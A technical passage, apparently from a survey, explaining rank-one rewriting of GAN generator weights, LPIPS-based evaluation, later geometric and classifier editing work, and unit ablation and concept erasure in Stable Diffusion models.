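| Change a broad attribute, such as age | A latent direction, or several style channels together | A classifier and about 20,000 scored pictures, or a text prompt | Correlated attributes change, such as glasses |
| Change the viewpoint or room layout | A latent direction in the first few layers | A classifier, or GANSpace or SeFa and a person to name the results | Objects or identity may change if the edit includes later layers |
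| Change the colour scheme | A latent direction in the last layers | The same as for viewpoint | The whole picture changes |
| Explore what a generator can vary | GANSpace or SeFa directions | No labels, but time to look through them | Attributes come mixed together, and small features may be missing |

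## How to rewrite a rule in the generator's weights

Forcing units or moving along a latent direction changes one picture at a time. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) instead changed the generator's weights, so that every picture it draws afterwards follows a new rule. From a few examples of horses' heads and one hat, they produced a generator that puts hats on its horses. In a blog post announcing the paper, Bau (2020) compares the earlier edits to changing fields in one database record, and the new ones to changing the logic of the program.

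A "rule" is a regular link between a context and what the generator draws there. In his thesis, Bau gives the example of towers having pointed roofs rather than leafy branches. He reasons that the activations hold the data for one picture, so the rules must be in the weights. The aim is to find a small change in the weights that puts treetops on all the towers and leaves everything else unchanged.

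MIT News' *Rewriting the rules of machine-generated art* (2020) traces the idea to the church generator's failure to draw doors in the sky. Bau thought these failures looked like the effect of an "if" statement in a program, and he searched the generator's layers for an equivalent.

### Why fine-tuning overfits

The obvious approach is to make a few target pictures by hand and train the generator further until it produces them. This is called fine-tuning, and its objective has two terms:

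$$\theta_1=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_z\big[\ell(G(z;\theta_0),\,G(z;\theta))\big]+\lambda\sum_i \ell\big(x_{*i},\,G(z_i;\theta)\big)$$

G is the generator, θ₀ its original weights and ℓ a measure of how different two pictures look. The first term penalises changes to ordinary pictures. The second penalises differences between the picture generated from each example's latent vector z_i and that example's target. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

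The StyleGAN2 models that Bau and colleagues edited have about 30 million weights, far more than a handful of examples can determine. Many changes to the weights would put a hat on the example horse. Some would put hats on horses in general, while others would depend on this horse's colour or the fence behind it. The first term even penalizes the general solution, because it treats a hat on any other horse as an unwanted change.

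Bau and colleagues report that fine-tuning all the weights quickly fits the appearance of the examples but generalises poorly. But *Rewriting Geometric Rules of a GAN* (2022) reports that tuning all the weights worked about as well as tuning one layer when style mixing added variety to the training examples. The overfitting may therefore come as much from too little variety in the examples as from tuning too many weights.

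Bau and colleagues instead changed the weights of only one layer and compared features at that layer's output rather than finished pictures. They also limited the weight changes to one or a few directions, which they derived by treating the layer as a memory.

### A layer as a memory

The convolution formula given earlier collects the inputs to one output location. The same multiplications can also be grouped by input location. Take a layer with 512 input units, 256 output units and 3×3 neighbourhoods. The activations at one input location form a vector k of 512 numbers. That location contributes a 3×3 patch to each of the 256 output grids, which makes a vector v of 2,304 numbers. With the weights rearranged into a matrix of 2,304 rows and 512 columns,

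$$v=Wk$$

The layer adds patches from neighbouring locations together where they overlap. Bau and colleagues call k the key and v the value. In their generators, one key closely matches similar places in many pictures, such as the tops of towers. Its value is a pattern of features that the later layers turn into a shape, such as a pointed roof.

A matrix used this way is a linear associative memory, which Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson described independently in 1972. The simplest version has keys of length one that are all perpendicular to each other:

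$$W=\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$$

Multiplying this matrix by one of the keys returns exactly that key's value, because the products with all the other keys are zero. But a space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 perpendicular keys, and a generator's layer processes far more distinct locations than that. Kohonen's solution was to accept some error and choose the matrix that makes the total squared error as small as possible:

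$$W_0=\arg\min_W\sum_i\lVert v_i-Wk_i\rVert^2$$

Bau and colleagues hypothesize that each layer of a trained generator is a memory of this kind, although no one gave it a list of keys and values to store.

### The smallest change that stores a new value

Suppose k* is the key for tower tops and v* is the value that draws a treetop. The new weights W₁ have to satisfy W₁k* = v* while changing the outputs for other keys as little as possible. The average squared change in the output is

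$$\mathbb{E}_k\lVert(W_1-W_0)k\rVert^2=\operatorname{Tr}\big((W_1-W_0)\,C\,(W_1-W_0)^{\top}\big),\qquad C=\mathbb{E}_k[kk^{\top}]$$

C is a 512×512 table of the average product of every pair of activations, so it records which units tend to be active together. Minimising this expression under the constraint, with one Lagrange multiplier for each row of W, gives

$$(W_1-W_0)\,C=\Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

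Multiplying both sides by C⁻¹ gives the edit:

$$W_1=W_0+\Lambda d^{\top},\qquad d=C^{-1}k_*,\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-W_0k_*}{d^{\top}k_*}$$

Λ is a column of 2,304 numbers and dᵀ is a row of 512, so their product is a rank-one edit. Only the 2,304 numbers in Λ have to be chosen, instead of all 1.2 million weights in the layer.

At a location with key k, the edit adds Λ(dᵀk) to the output. The scalar dᵀk measures how well the location matches the context, and it scales the added pattern Λ. A location that matches half as well as k* gets half the change, and a location with a match of zero keeps its old output.

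The direction d depends on the key but not on the new value. Each row of W computes one of the 2,304 output numbers, and its update must change the result for k* by a required amount while disturbing the results for other keys as little as possible. Only this amount differs between rows, and it just scales the update up or down. Replacing the pointed roof with a dome instead of a treetop would therefore use the same d and a different Λ. On the project page, Bau and colleagues describe this as a "line of memory" that holds one rule and that a user can freely rewrite.

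Bau and colleagues derive the formula from their hypothesis that the layer is an optimal memory. They assume that the old weights minimise the error in the stored values, and they choose new weights that do the same under the added constraint. Subtracting one condition from the other eliminates the stored values, which are unknown. But the derivation above gives the same formula without this hypothesis, because it only minimises the average change in the output. A successful edit therefore isn't evidence that the layer is an optimal memory, though it does suggest that the key picks out the right places.

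They estimate C once by averaging kkᵀ over generated pictures, then reuse it for every edit to that layer. The code's instructions, as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, use 1,000 pictures. Even on an 8×8 grid, that would supply 64,000 keys.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) extends the same mathematics to many keys at once in language models, and *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) uses the rank-one edit to correct classifiers.

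### A worked example with two units

Let W₀ be the identity matrix, so that every key is its own value. Suppose a layer receives three keys equally often: (1, 2), (2, 1) and (1, −1). Averaging kkᵀ over them gives

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad C^{-1}=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The edit should send k* = (1, 0) to v* = (0, 1). The direction is d = C⁻¹k* = (2/3, −1/3), and its match with k* is 2/3. The output for k* has to change by (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Dividing by 2/3 gives Λ = (−1.5, 1.5), so

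$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1.5\\1.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac23&-\tfrac13\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\1&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

A plainer edit would ignore C and use k* itself as the direction. This gives a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), which also sends k* to (0, 1). The two edits differ in what they do to the ordinary keys:

| Key and original output | Output, edit along d | Squared change | Output, edit along k* | Squared change |
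|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 0 | (0, 3) | 2 |
| (2, 1) | (0.5, 2.5) | 4.5 | (0, 3) | 8 |
| (1, −1) | (−0.5, 0.5) | 4.5 | (0, 0) | 2 |
| Average | | 3 | | 4 |

The edit along d leaves the output for the key (1, 2) unchanged because that key's match with d is 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0. The two activations tend to rise together in ordinary keys, but only the first is active in k*. Activity in the second unit is therefore a sign that a key isn't k*, so d gives that unit a negative weight.

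The edit along d disturbs the key (1, −1) more, because the method minimises the average disturbance and can increase it for individual keys. In a church generator, sky contributes much more to C than doors do because it fills many more locations. The edit is therefore likely to disturb the sky less than the doors.

### Layers that aren't linear

In a real generator, the matrix multiplication is only one step in a block that also includes offsets, a nonlinear function and normalization or style scaling. Write f(k; W) for the output of the whole block. There is no longer a formula for Λ, but d still works as a direction because it depends only on the keys that enter the block. Bau and colleagues therefore keep d and search for Λ by gradient descent:

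$$\Lambda=\arg\min_\Lambda\big\lVert v_*-f(k_*;\,W_0+\Lambda d^{\top})\big\rVert$$

For StyleGAN2, the code splits the style scaling from the convolution so that it can edit the underlying weights that all pictures share.

In their main method, Bau and colleagues let all of the layer's weights change freely for a few steps, then pull the total change ΔW back to the allowed direction. For a rank-one edit, this means replacing each row of ΔW with its component along d:

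$$\Delta W\leftarrow\frac{\Delta W\,d\,d^{\top}}{d^{\top}d}$$

This technique is projected gradient descent. The paper describes projecting after every step, but the StyleGAN2 experiments run for 2,001 steps, projecting every 10 steps and once more at the end.

In the worked example, a single projection at the end of training wouldn't be enough. Suppose unconstrained training produces the plain edit along k*, which changes the output for k* by the full (−1, 1). Projecting that edit onto d reduces the change to (−0.8, 0.8), so a fifth of the requested change is missing. If training makes up the shortfall and the program projects again, 4% is missing, and after a third round less than 1% is.

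### Reducing examples to a few directions

A hat covers more than one location in the feature map, so a single edit usually involves several keys. Each one has its own direction d_i = C⁻¹k_i. With S of these as the columns of a matrix D, the edit becomes

$$W_1=W_0+\Lambda D^{\top}$$

where Λ now has S columns. Every extra direction adds 2,304 free numbers, which makes the target easier to fit but brings back some of the risk of overfitting. Bau and colleagues therefore compress the user's examples into fewer directions:

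1. Multiply each example key by C^(−1/2). This rescaling, called whitening, gives ordinary keys the same average squared size in every direction.
2. Find the S perpendicular directions that capture as much as possible of the rescaled examples.
3. Multiply these directions by C^(−1/2) again, which makes them usable with the original keys.

With one example and one direction, this gives C⁻¹k* again, apart from its length.

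Whitening keeps strong but uninformative activations from dominating. Suppose two uncorrelated units have typical activations of 10 and 1 overall, and activations of about 10 and 5 on horses' heads. Whitening rescales the head activations to 1 and 5. The direction then mostly follows the second unit, whose activation is unusual on heads, even though the first unit is more active there. Bau and colleagues justify the procedure with information theory. If ordinary keys follow a normal distribution, these directions preserve the most information about the user's selection.

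In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) describe a slightly different order for their edits. They first find the main direction of the selected keys, then multiply it by C⁻¹. The two orders give the same result for one key but can give different results for several.

Most edits shown in the paper use one direction. Removing glasses from faces used three, while replacing domes with spires and removing the trees in front of churches used ten each. What a person would call one rule may therefore need more than one "line of memory".

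Switching off a unit is also a rank-one edit. Setting one of the layer's input units to zero everywhere has the same effect on the layer's output as setting that unit's column of W to zero. The direction d is then 1 for that unit and 0 for every other. Rewriting is more flexible because d can match a combination of units and Λ can add a new pattern as well as remove an old one.

### Copy, paste and context

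Bau and colleagues built an interface that collects everything the method needs from three actions. To put hats on horses, the user works with generated pictures as follows:

1. **Copy.** Brush over a rider's helmet. The program reduces the marked area to the layer's grid and stores the layer's output there as the target value.
2. **Paste.** Place the helmet on one horse's head. The activations that enter the layer at that spot become the keys to fit.
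3. **Context.** Mark the heads of several horses in other pictures. The program computes d from the keys at those places.

The context examples determine where the edit acts, and the pasted example determines what it adds. Applying the edit takes about eight seconds on one graphics card and needs no new photographs.

The derivation used one key for both jobs. Separating the jobs helps because the key at a single horse's head probably also reflects that horse's colour and pose, so a direction based on it could miss other horses. The main direction shared by the keys at several horses' heads is more likely to represent heads in general, because those horses differ in colour and pose.

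The match with d can also be used to find relevant pictures. To illustrate each edit, Bau and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures and showed the twelve that scored highest in the context direction d. These pictures show the edit where it should be strongest, so they don't show how it affects a typical picture.

Like unit insertion, this interface can only add something the generator already draws. The original horse generator never drew hats on horses, and there were none in its training photographs, but it did draw riders with hats. The edit links an existing context, the horse, to an existing pattern, the hat.

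Even when both the context and the goal exist, linking them may be hard. In his talk *Rewriting Generative Networks*, Bau (2020) presents the door in the sky as a difficult case. The context is a patch of sky above a rooftop, and the goal is a door.

### Choosing the layer

The memory view treats each location's value as a separate piece of the picture, but in a convolutional network neighbouring locations affect one another. If a patch of features draws a dome only when the right features surround it, changing the value at one location won't reliably add a dome. The method therefore needs a layer whose patches keep their meaning regardless of what surrounds them.

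To find such layers, Bau and colleagues took a patch of a feature map, set every other location to zero and let the later layers draw the result. They used FID to compare these isolated patches with crops of the same size from complete pictures. A low FID means the patches look much the same with or without their neighbours. By this test, the best feature-map layers for editing are 6 to 11 in StyleGAN2, and 4 and above in Progressive GAN.

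The numbering differs between the two designs. StyleGAN2's learned starting grid counts as its first feature map, so its seventh convolution produces feature map 8. Bau and colleagues edited that convolution in the church generator and the ninth in the face generator. The input and output feature maps of both convolutions are within the recommended range.

Bau and colleagues also checked individual patches and found that the generator usually drew the same object from a patch in isolation as in the full picture. A low FID doesn't guarantee this, because a dome that turned into a convincing piece of wall might hardly affect the score.

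The test also can't identify which of the suitable layers holds a particular rule. To edit how light reflects in a Progressive GAN's kitchens, Bau and colleagues ran the optimisation separately at each layer and kept layer 6, where a rank-one change came closest to the target.

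## What rewriting achieved and where it fell short

A good edit changes the intended feature in most pictures and leaves everything else alone. Bau and colleagues tested for both in 2020, using 10,000 generated pictures for each of three edits to StyleGAN2 models. Two edits replaced church domes, one with pointed spires and the other with treetops. The third turned closed lips into open-mouthed smiles. The researchers could count the intended changes with a segmenter or an attribute classifier, but to measure the unintended ones they needed a way to score how different two pictures look.

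### LPIPS

Comparing pixel values is a poor way to do this, because blurring a picture changes its appearance a lot and its pixel values only a little. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, compared the features that a trained image network computes from the two pictures. Their measure is LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. Despite the name it is a distance, so identical pictures score 0 and larger values mean a bigger difference:

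$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x')=\sum_l\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_p\big\lVert w_l\odot(\hat y_l(p)-\hat y'_l(p))\big\rVert^2$$

Here ŷ_l(p) is the list of activations in layer l at location p, scaled to length one, and N_l is the number of locations in that layer. The vector w_l gives each unit a weight. Suppose a layer has two units, both with weight 1, and their activations at some location are (3, 4) in one picture and (4, 3) in the other. Scaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so this location contributes 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 before averaging.

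The researchers trained the weights on part of a set of 484,000 human judgments. For each judgment, a person saw a patch of 64×64 pixels with two distorted copies and chose the copy closer to the original. Across the test sets, squared pixel differences matched 63.2% of human choices, and AlexNet's features matched 68.9% even before the weights were trained. People agreed with each other 73.9% of the time. LPIPS therefore tracks human judgment better than pixel comparison does, though imperfectly, and it reflects small-scale appearance more than the meaning of a scene.

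### Domes, treetops and smiles

Bau and colleagues used LPIPS to compare each edited picture with the unedited one from the same latent vector, after masking the domes or lips that they meant to change. The table gives the share of dome pixels changed as intended or the share of smiling faces, followed by LPIPS in the rest of the picture:

| Method | Domes to spires | Domes to trees | Smiling faces |
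|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.03% / 0.02 | 48.65% / 0.03 | 84.37% / 0.04 |
| Optimising Λ directly | 80.03% / 0.10 | 59.43% / 0.13 | 87.44% / 0.14 |
| Direction from one picture | 90.14% / 0.04 | 39.72% / 0.03 | 82.12% / 0.05 |
| One layer, any direction | 80.69% / 0.29 | 41.32% / 0.45 | 90.94% / 0.30 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 41.16% / 0.36 | 10.16% / 0.31 | 85.78% / 0.40 |
| Copying the edited pixels | 69.99% / 0.08 | 46.44% / 0.09 | 94.81% / 0.32 |
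| No edit | | | 78.37% |

The last method doesn't change the generator. It aligns each new picture with the edited example and pastes the new pixels in.

The edit that turned domes into spires is the clearest success. It changed more than twice as many dome pixels as full fine-tuning and disturbed the rest of the picture far less. This precision depended on limiting the direction of the weight change. Training one layer without that limit still changed most domes, but LPIPS elsewhere was 0.29 instead of 0.02.

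The smile edit was much weaker. About 22% of faces weren't smiling to begin with, and the edit raised the share of smiling faces by 6 percentage points. Several other methods added more smiles but changed the rest of the face more. The classifier may understate the effect, because a closed-mouth smile that becomes an open-mouthed one counts as a smile both before and after.

The treetop edit shows a similar trade-off. Direct optimisation of Λ changed more domes than the full method but altered the surroundings about four times as much, as measured by LPIPS. The difference between the spire and treetop results is harder to interpret, because the spire edit used ten directions and the treetop edit only one.

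Crowd workers also judged realism. They preferred the unedited church to the one with spires in 63.8% of 1,000 comparisons, so the spire edit made the pictures less convincing. They had no clear preference for smiles, choosing the unedited face 50.9% of the time.

All the StyleGAN2 tests used truncation, moving each intermediate latent vector halfway towards the average. Truncated pictures are less varied than the generator's full output, so the edits might work less reliably on unusual churches and faces.

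### Watermarks, with and without units

Bau and colleagues also compared rewriting with ablation. The StyleGAN2 church generator sometimes draws text that resembles the watermarks on stock photos in its training data, across the middle or bottom of a picture. To test ablation, they marked this text in ten pictures, ranked units by how unusually strong their activations were there, and zeroed the top 30 or 60.

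For the rank-one edit, they computed the direction d from the same ten pictures. The target was one picture in which zeroing 30 units had removed the watermark cleanly, so the edit relied on ablation for its example. They counted visible watermarks in 1,000 pictures:

| Change to the generator | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units off | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units off | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one edit | 0 | 0 |

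Zeroing 60 units also began to distort the churches, while the rank-one edit changed little besides the watermark text. The edit clearly removed bottom watermarks better than zeroing units did, though finding none in 1,000 pictures doesn't rule out a rate of up to about 0.3%.

The result is surprising at first, because zeroing 30 units changes the weights along 30 directions and the edit changes them along only one. But each of the 30 directions has to follow a single unit, and a unit that helps to draw text may also help to draw walls. Suppose two units have activations of (1, 2) on a watermark and (2, 1) on a wall, and the layer passes them on unchanged. The direction (−1, 2) gives a match of −1 + 4 = 3 with the watermark and −2 + 2 = 0 with the wall. An edit along it can therefore remove one without touching the other:

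| Change | Watermark | Wall |
|---|---|---|
| Second unit off | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Both units off | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Edit along (−1, 2) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |

This is compatible with the AlexNet experiment, in which single units matched far more concepts than random mixtures of units did. A random mixture is unlikely to fit any concept, but a mixture chosen for one concept can fit it better than any single unit. Unit labels are therefore a good way to find out what a generator draws, but single units may not be the best targets for editing.

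The comparison changes both the direction and the replacement for the activation, though. Ablation always sets an activation to zero, while Λ was trained to reproduce a clean picture, so some of the advantage may come from the better replacement. Training Λ with d restricted to individual units would measure the effect of the direction alone.

### Reversing a rule about light

Neither removing nor adding an object changes how two parts of a scene affect each other. In a Progressive GAN trained on kitchens, adding windows to a wall brightens the reflections on shiny tables, and removing windows dims them. Bau and colleagues reversed this rule in three steps:

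1. They generated 15 kitchens in two versions each, one with the window units switched on and one with them switched off.
2. A user marked places far from the windows where the reflected light differed between the two versions.
3. They trained layer 6 to make the marked places dark when there was a window and bright when there wasn't, limiting the weight change to a single direction.

In the edited generator, adding windows makes the tabletop reflections dimmer.

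Switching off "reflection units" couldn't produce this reversal, because it would dim the table with or without a window. A reversal requires a signal that differs between the two cases. As a simplified example, let m be 1 at the table when the room has a window and −1 when it doesn't, and let the table's brightness be 0.5 + 0.3m. The brightness is then 0.8 with a window and 0.2 without, and adding −0.6m swaps the two values. If a change at one layer can do this, information about the distant window must have reached the table's part of the feature map by that layer.

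The evidence consists of example pictures. Bau and colleagues don't report how often the reversal works in new kitchens or how much else it changes. A change along one direction of the weights can still affect many parts of a picture.

### What a context calls for

Unit insertion requires a user to choose where to put the object in every picture. The edit that puts hats on horses removes this step, because the features of a horse's head now lead the layer to produce a hat. The hats appear on horses of different shapes, sizes and poses. Another edit lengthened the horses' tails, and the new tails varied in colour and shape to suit each horse.

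The low score for turning domes into trees probably comes partly from alignment problems or from a segmenter that doesn't recognise a treetop on a tower. Copying tree pixels straight into the picture also scored much lower than copying spires (46% against 70%), even though pasted pixels don't pass through the generator. The generator's later layers could also lower the score by suppressing such an unlikely combination, as they seem to when someone tries to insert a door in the sky.

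Rewriting can also leave parts of an object behind. An edit to remove glasses from faces left the side arms in some pictures, along with the distortion caused by the lenses. The features at an ear or behind a lens probably differ from those at the front of a frame, so a direction that matches the frame can fail to match them. The method can't add an object that the generator never draws, because it has nothing to copy.

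### Changing shapes

*Rewriting Geometric Rules of a GAN* (2022) avoids part of this limit by taking the new shape from the user. The user drags control points on up to ten generated pictures, for example to stretch a cat's ears, and a standard warping method computes the target pictures. Training then changes the generator until its output for the same latent vectors is close to the targets, as measured by LPIPS.

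Training on ten examples would normally lead to overfitting, so the method uses style mixing to create more. It keeps each example's latent code for the early layers, which control shape, and samples a new random code for the later layers, which control colour and texture. The cat's ears stay in the same place, so the same warp still applies.

The researchers tested this on StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2, with five held-out warps for each edit. The table gives LPIPS against the correct warp in the edited region, then in the rest of the picture:

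| Method | Cats | Horses | Houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 rewriting, 1 direction | 0.53 / 0.10 | 0.52 / 0.06 | 0.61 / 0.16 |
| 2020 rewriting, 50 directions | 0.53 / 0.11 | 0.51 / 0.06 | 0.58 / 0.20 |
| All weights, no style mixing | 0.40 / 0.08 | 0.43 / 0.08 | 0.50 / 0.15 |
| All weights, style mixing | 0.28 / 0.07 | 0.25 / 0.06 | 0.36 / 0.11 |
| One layer, 50 directions, style mixing | 0.30 / 0.08 | 0.30 / 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.11 |

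The 2020 method hardly changed the shapes, and giving it 50 directions instead of one made little difference. The researchers attribute this to its objective, which suits copying and pasting. With style mixing, training all the weights worked slightly better in the edited region than limiting the change to one layer. The main advantage of the smaller edit is that it takes up about 0.6 MB instead of 60 MB. Both versions take 20 to 40 minutes to train, compared with about eight seconds for a 2020 edit.

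The researchers could also combine edits by adding their weight changes:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\sum_k\alpha_k(\theta_k-\theta)$$

θ is the original generator, θ_k the generator after edit k, and α_k the strength of that edit. Adding a change in face shape to a change in eye shape gave cats with both. They judged these combinations by eye.

When all ten examples warped only the left ear, the edited generator couldn't reproduce the change. When the researchers then excluded the right half of every picture from the training loss, both ears changed. They conclude that the generator is biased towards symmetry. The likely reason is that the same weights draw both ears, so an edit can separate them only if the features carry enough information about left and right. Inserting units avoids this problem because the user chooses the location.

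Two other edits worked only partly. An attempt to turn house windows into hourglass shapes changed only a few of them, perhaps because windows vary so much. A star added to cats' foreheads appeared in the right place but was blurry, so supplying the pixels by hand didn't fully make up for an object missing from the generator.

### Choosing the edit automatically

Rashad, Ahmed and Heyrani Nobari (2021), in *CreativeGAN*, replaced the user with a program that looks for unusual designs. They trained StyleGAN2 on pictures of bicycles, generated 1,000 new ones and scored each by how much its features differed from those of the 50 most similar training pictures. For each of the 20 most unusual bicycles, the program found the part responsible, such as the frame or handlebar, and copied it. The program used the corresponding parts of five randomly chosen bicycles as the context, then rewrote the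 generator using the 2020 method with 15 directions.

In all seven examples, the edited generator's average novelty score was higher than the original's. A second measure, based on the structure of the pictures, also showed greater novelty in six. New handlebars left the rest of the bicycle almost unchanged. New frames often distorted the wheels slightly, and the most extreme frame produced some broken frames and missing saddles. The researchers suggest that the generator doesn't separate frames from wheels well enough.

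The novelty scores are weak evidence of better design. *CreativeGAN* used the same kind of score to choose the unusual parts, and a broken frame can also score as novel because it is unlike anything in the training data. The paper does not test whether a bicycle would work.

### Classifiers and language models

A classifier offers a clearer test of whether a rule generalises, because its answers are right or wrong. In 2021, Santurkar and colleagues edited an image classifier to treat snow on a road as asphalt, using a single photograph of a police van with snow texture pasted over the road. The edit reduced errors on real photographs of several other kinds of vehicle in snow, while fine-tuning on the same example didn't help. On 246 test photographs that contained snow, the edited classifier made only three more mistakes than the original, which lowered accuracy from 92.27% to 91.05%.

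In another test, they edited CLIP, the network that matches pictures with text. A piece of paper with "iPod" written on it had made CLIP classify household objects as iPods. Mapping the written word to a blank area corrected all of these errors. Fine-tuning corrected many of them but caused new problems, such as making CLIP link the word to whatever object was in the training example.

Santurkar and colleagues then ran a larger test with artificial changes, such as giving vehicles wooden wheels. With three examples from one class, editing often removed more than 20% of the errors in other classes, while fine-tuning usually caused more errors there than it fixed. However, they needed more than those three examples, because they used further labelled pictures to choose the layer and training settings. They also didn't include anything like style mixing, which had helped fine-tuning a lot in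 the geometric tests.

In 2022 a method called ROME used rank-one edits to change facts in language models. That work raised the question of whether finding where a network stores something also shows where to edit it. Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that where a fact is stored doesn't predict where editing works best.

The same caution applies to image generators, where researchers mostly chose layers by trying them. In the geometric tests, the second convolution worked best for broad changes of shape and the ninth for finer ones. *CreativeGAN* used layer 6 for frames and layer 8 for handlebars because the results looked best. Layer 6 also worked best for reversing the kitchen reflections, but that doesn't establish that the original rule is stored there. The edit could be cancelling an effect that several layers produce together.

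## Finding and switching off units in diffusion models

A GAN's generator draws a picture in one pass, so an edit to its units happens once. A diffusion model runs the same network dozens of times, removing a little noise each time. Switching off a unit in only one pass may have little effect, because later passes can redraw the object.

### The same network at every step

During training, the network receives a picture x₀ mixed with random noise ε, in proportions that depend on the step t:

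$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

When ᾱ_t is close to 0, x_t is almost pure noise, and when it is close to 1, x_t is almost the clean picture. The network learns to predict ε. Putting its prediction ε̂ into the formula and solving for x₀ gives an estimate of the finished picture:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

To generate a picture, a program starts with pure noise, uses the network's prediction to compute a slightly cleaner version, and feeds that version back into the network. Stable Diffusion, the family of text-to-image models used in most of the studies below, works on a compressed version of the picture and decompresses it at the end.

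The older Stable Diffusion models use a U-Net. Its first half shrinks the feature maps to a coarse grid, called the bottleneck, and its second half enlarges them again. Skip connections also carry feature maps directly from the first half to the second, so the bottleneck doesn't contain everything the later layers use, whereas layer4 of a Progressive GAN does.

The noisy picture also carries information from one step to the next. If an experimenter zeroes a dog unit only at step 20, a rough dog may already be visible in the noisy picture, and the unit is active again at step 21. Most of the methods below apply their edit at every step.

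The text prompt enters through cross-attention, as Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) explain in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each word or part of a word. Every location in the feature map computes a query, and every word computes a key and a value. (These keys and values belong to the attention mechanism and are different from those in the rewriting experiments.) With the queries, keys and values as the rows of Q, K and V, each location receives

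$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\Big(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\Big)V$$

This is an average of the words' values, weighted by how well each word's key matches the location's query. The constant d is the number of entries in a key. The word "dog" enters every cross-attention layer at every step, so the dog signal can return after an edit removes it from one layer.

Most programs also run the network twice per step, once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅, and amplify the difference:

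$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(\varnothing)+w\,\big[\epsilon(c)-\epsilon(\varnothing)\big]$$

With a guidance scale of w = 9, an edit that changes only the prompted prediction by 0.1 changes the result by 0.9, while an edit that changes both the prompted and unprompted predictions by 0.1 changes the result by only 0.1. Units that respond to the prompt can therefore have a much larger effect than units that behave the same with and without it.

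### Early searches

In 2022, Kwon, Jeong and Uh edited the activations at the bottleneck, which they called "h-space". Adding a suitable direction there changed an attribute such as a smile. This resembles moving along a latent direction in a GAN, because it changes many channels at once without singling any out.

*Cones* (2023) looked for much smaller pieces. It used gradients to find a cluster of "concept neurons" in the cross-attention weights that was tied to one subject, such as someone's pet. Switching these off made the subject appear in new scenes. In a GAN, ablation removes an object, but here the weights seem to have been suppressing the subject.

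*ConceptPrune* (2024) instead prunes weights in the feed-forward layers, which process each location's vector separately after attention. It scores each weight by comparing its contribution with and without the concept in the prompt, then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 200 prompts for each of six concepts: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a fish).

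After pruning, detectors failed to find the concept in 88.2% of pictures on average, compared with 14.2% before. Removing parachutes required pruning 0.99 million weights, or 0.09% of the model. Li and colleagues also used CLIP to measure how well pictures matched 200 unrelated prompts. The average score fell only slightly, from 25.75 to 25.56.

That average hides damage to related concepts. After *ConceptPrune* removed Van Gogh's style, a classifier failed to recognise five other artists' styles in 39.2% of pictures, up from 6.2%. The removal had almost no effect on five kinds of everyday object.

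### Twenty-three neurons for Van Gogh, fourteen for dogs

A more direct switch-off test comes from Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*. They define a "concept neuron" as one weight in the matrices that compute the queries, keys and values of cross-attention. This is a much smaller piece than a channel. They generate a picture for the concept c, score its match with the concept name using CLIP, and compute how sensitive that score is to each weight θ_i:

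$$G_i=\left|\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CLIPScore}(x,c)}{\partial\theta_i}\right|$$

A weight counts as a concept neuron if its sensitivity is more than two standard deviations above the mean. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, this gave 23 neurons for Van Gogh's style and 14 for "dog".

Switching off the 23 Van Gogh neurons removed the style, but it also damaged unrelated pictures, including one of a realistic man. The model still drew dogs with all 14 dog neurons off. Mansi and colleagues conclude that the Van Gogh neurons also hold information about other things, and that information about dogs is spread across the network.

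The evidence is a few sample pictures, with no removal rates or comparison with random neurons. Van Gogh's brushwork could disappear because the edit targeted it or because the edit degraded pictures generally, and the damage to the realistic man makes the second explanation more plausible. Switching off 23 random neurons would help distinguish the two explanations.

The counts of 14 and 23 are also surprisingly low. The key and value matrices alone contain about 19 million weights, and a two-standard-deviation cut-off would normally select thousands of them. The paper also plots average gradients for whole attention heads, each containing many weights. I suspect that 14 and 23 are numbers of heads, of which the model has a few hundred. If so, the experiment switched off much larger pieces of the model than the definition suggests.

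The dog result could also reflect how the neurons were chosen. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, so it may not predict what happens when a neuron is switched off entirely. Gradients can also miss interchangeable neurons, just as testing a GAN's units one at a time can miss interchangeable tree units.

### Overlap between concepts

Xie and colleagues point out that methods for removing concepts generally assume that different concepts are at least partly separate inside the model. To check how far this holds, Li and colleagues located 40 concepts from seven categories in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their "Unit Neuron" is a whole linear module (one matrix of weights and its offsets), which can contain more than a million weights. The model has about 264 of these modules.

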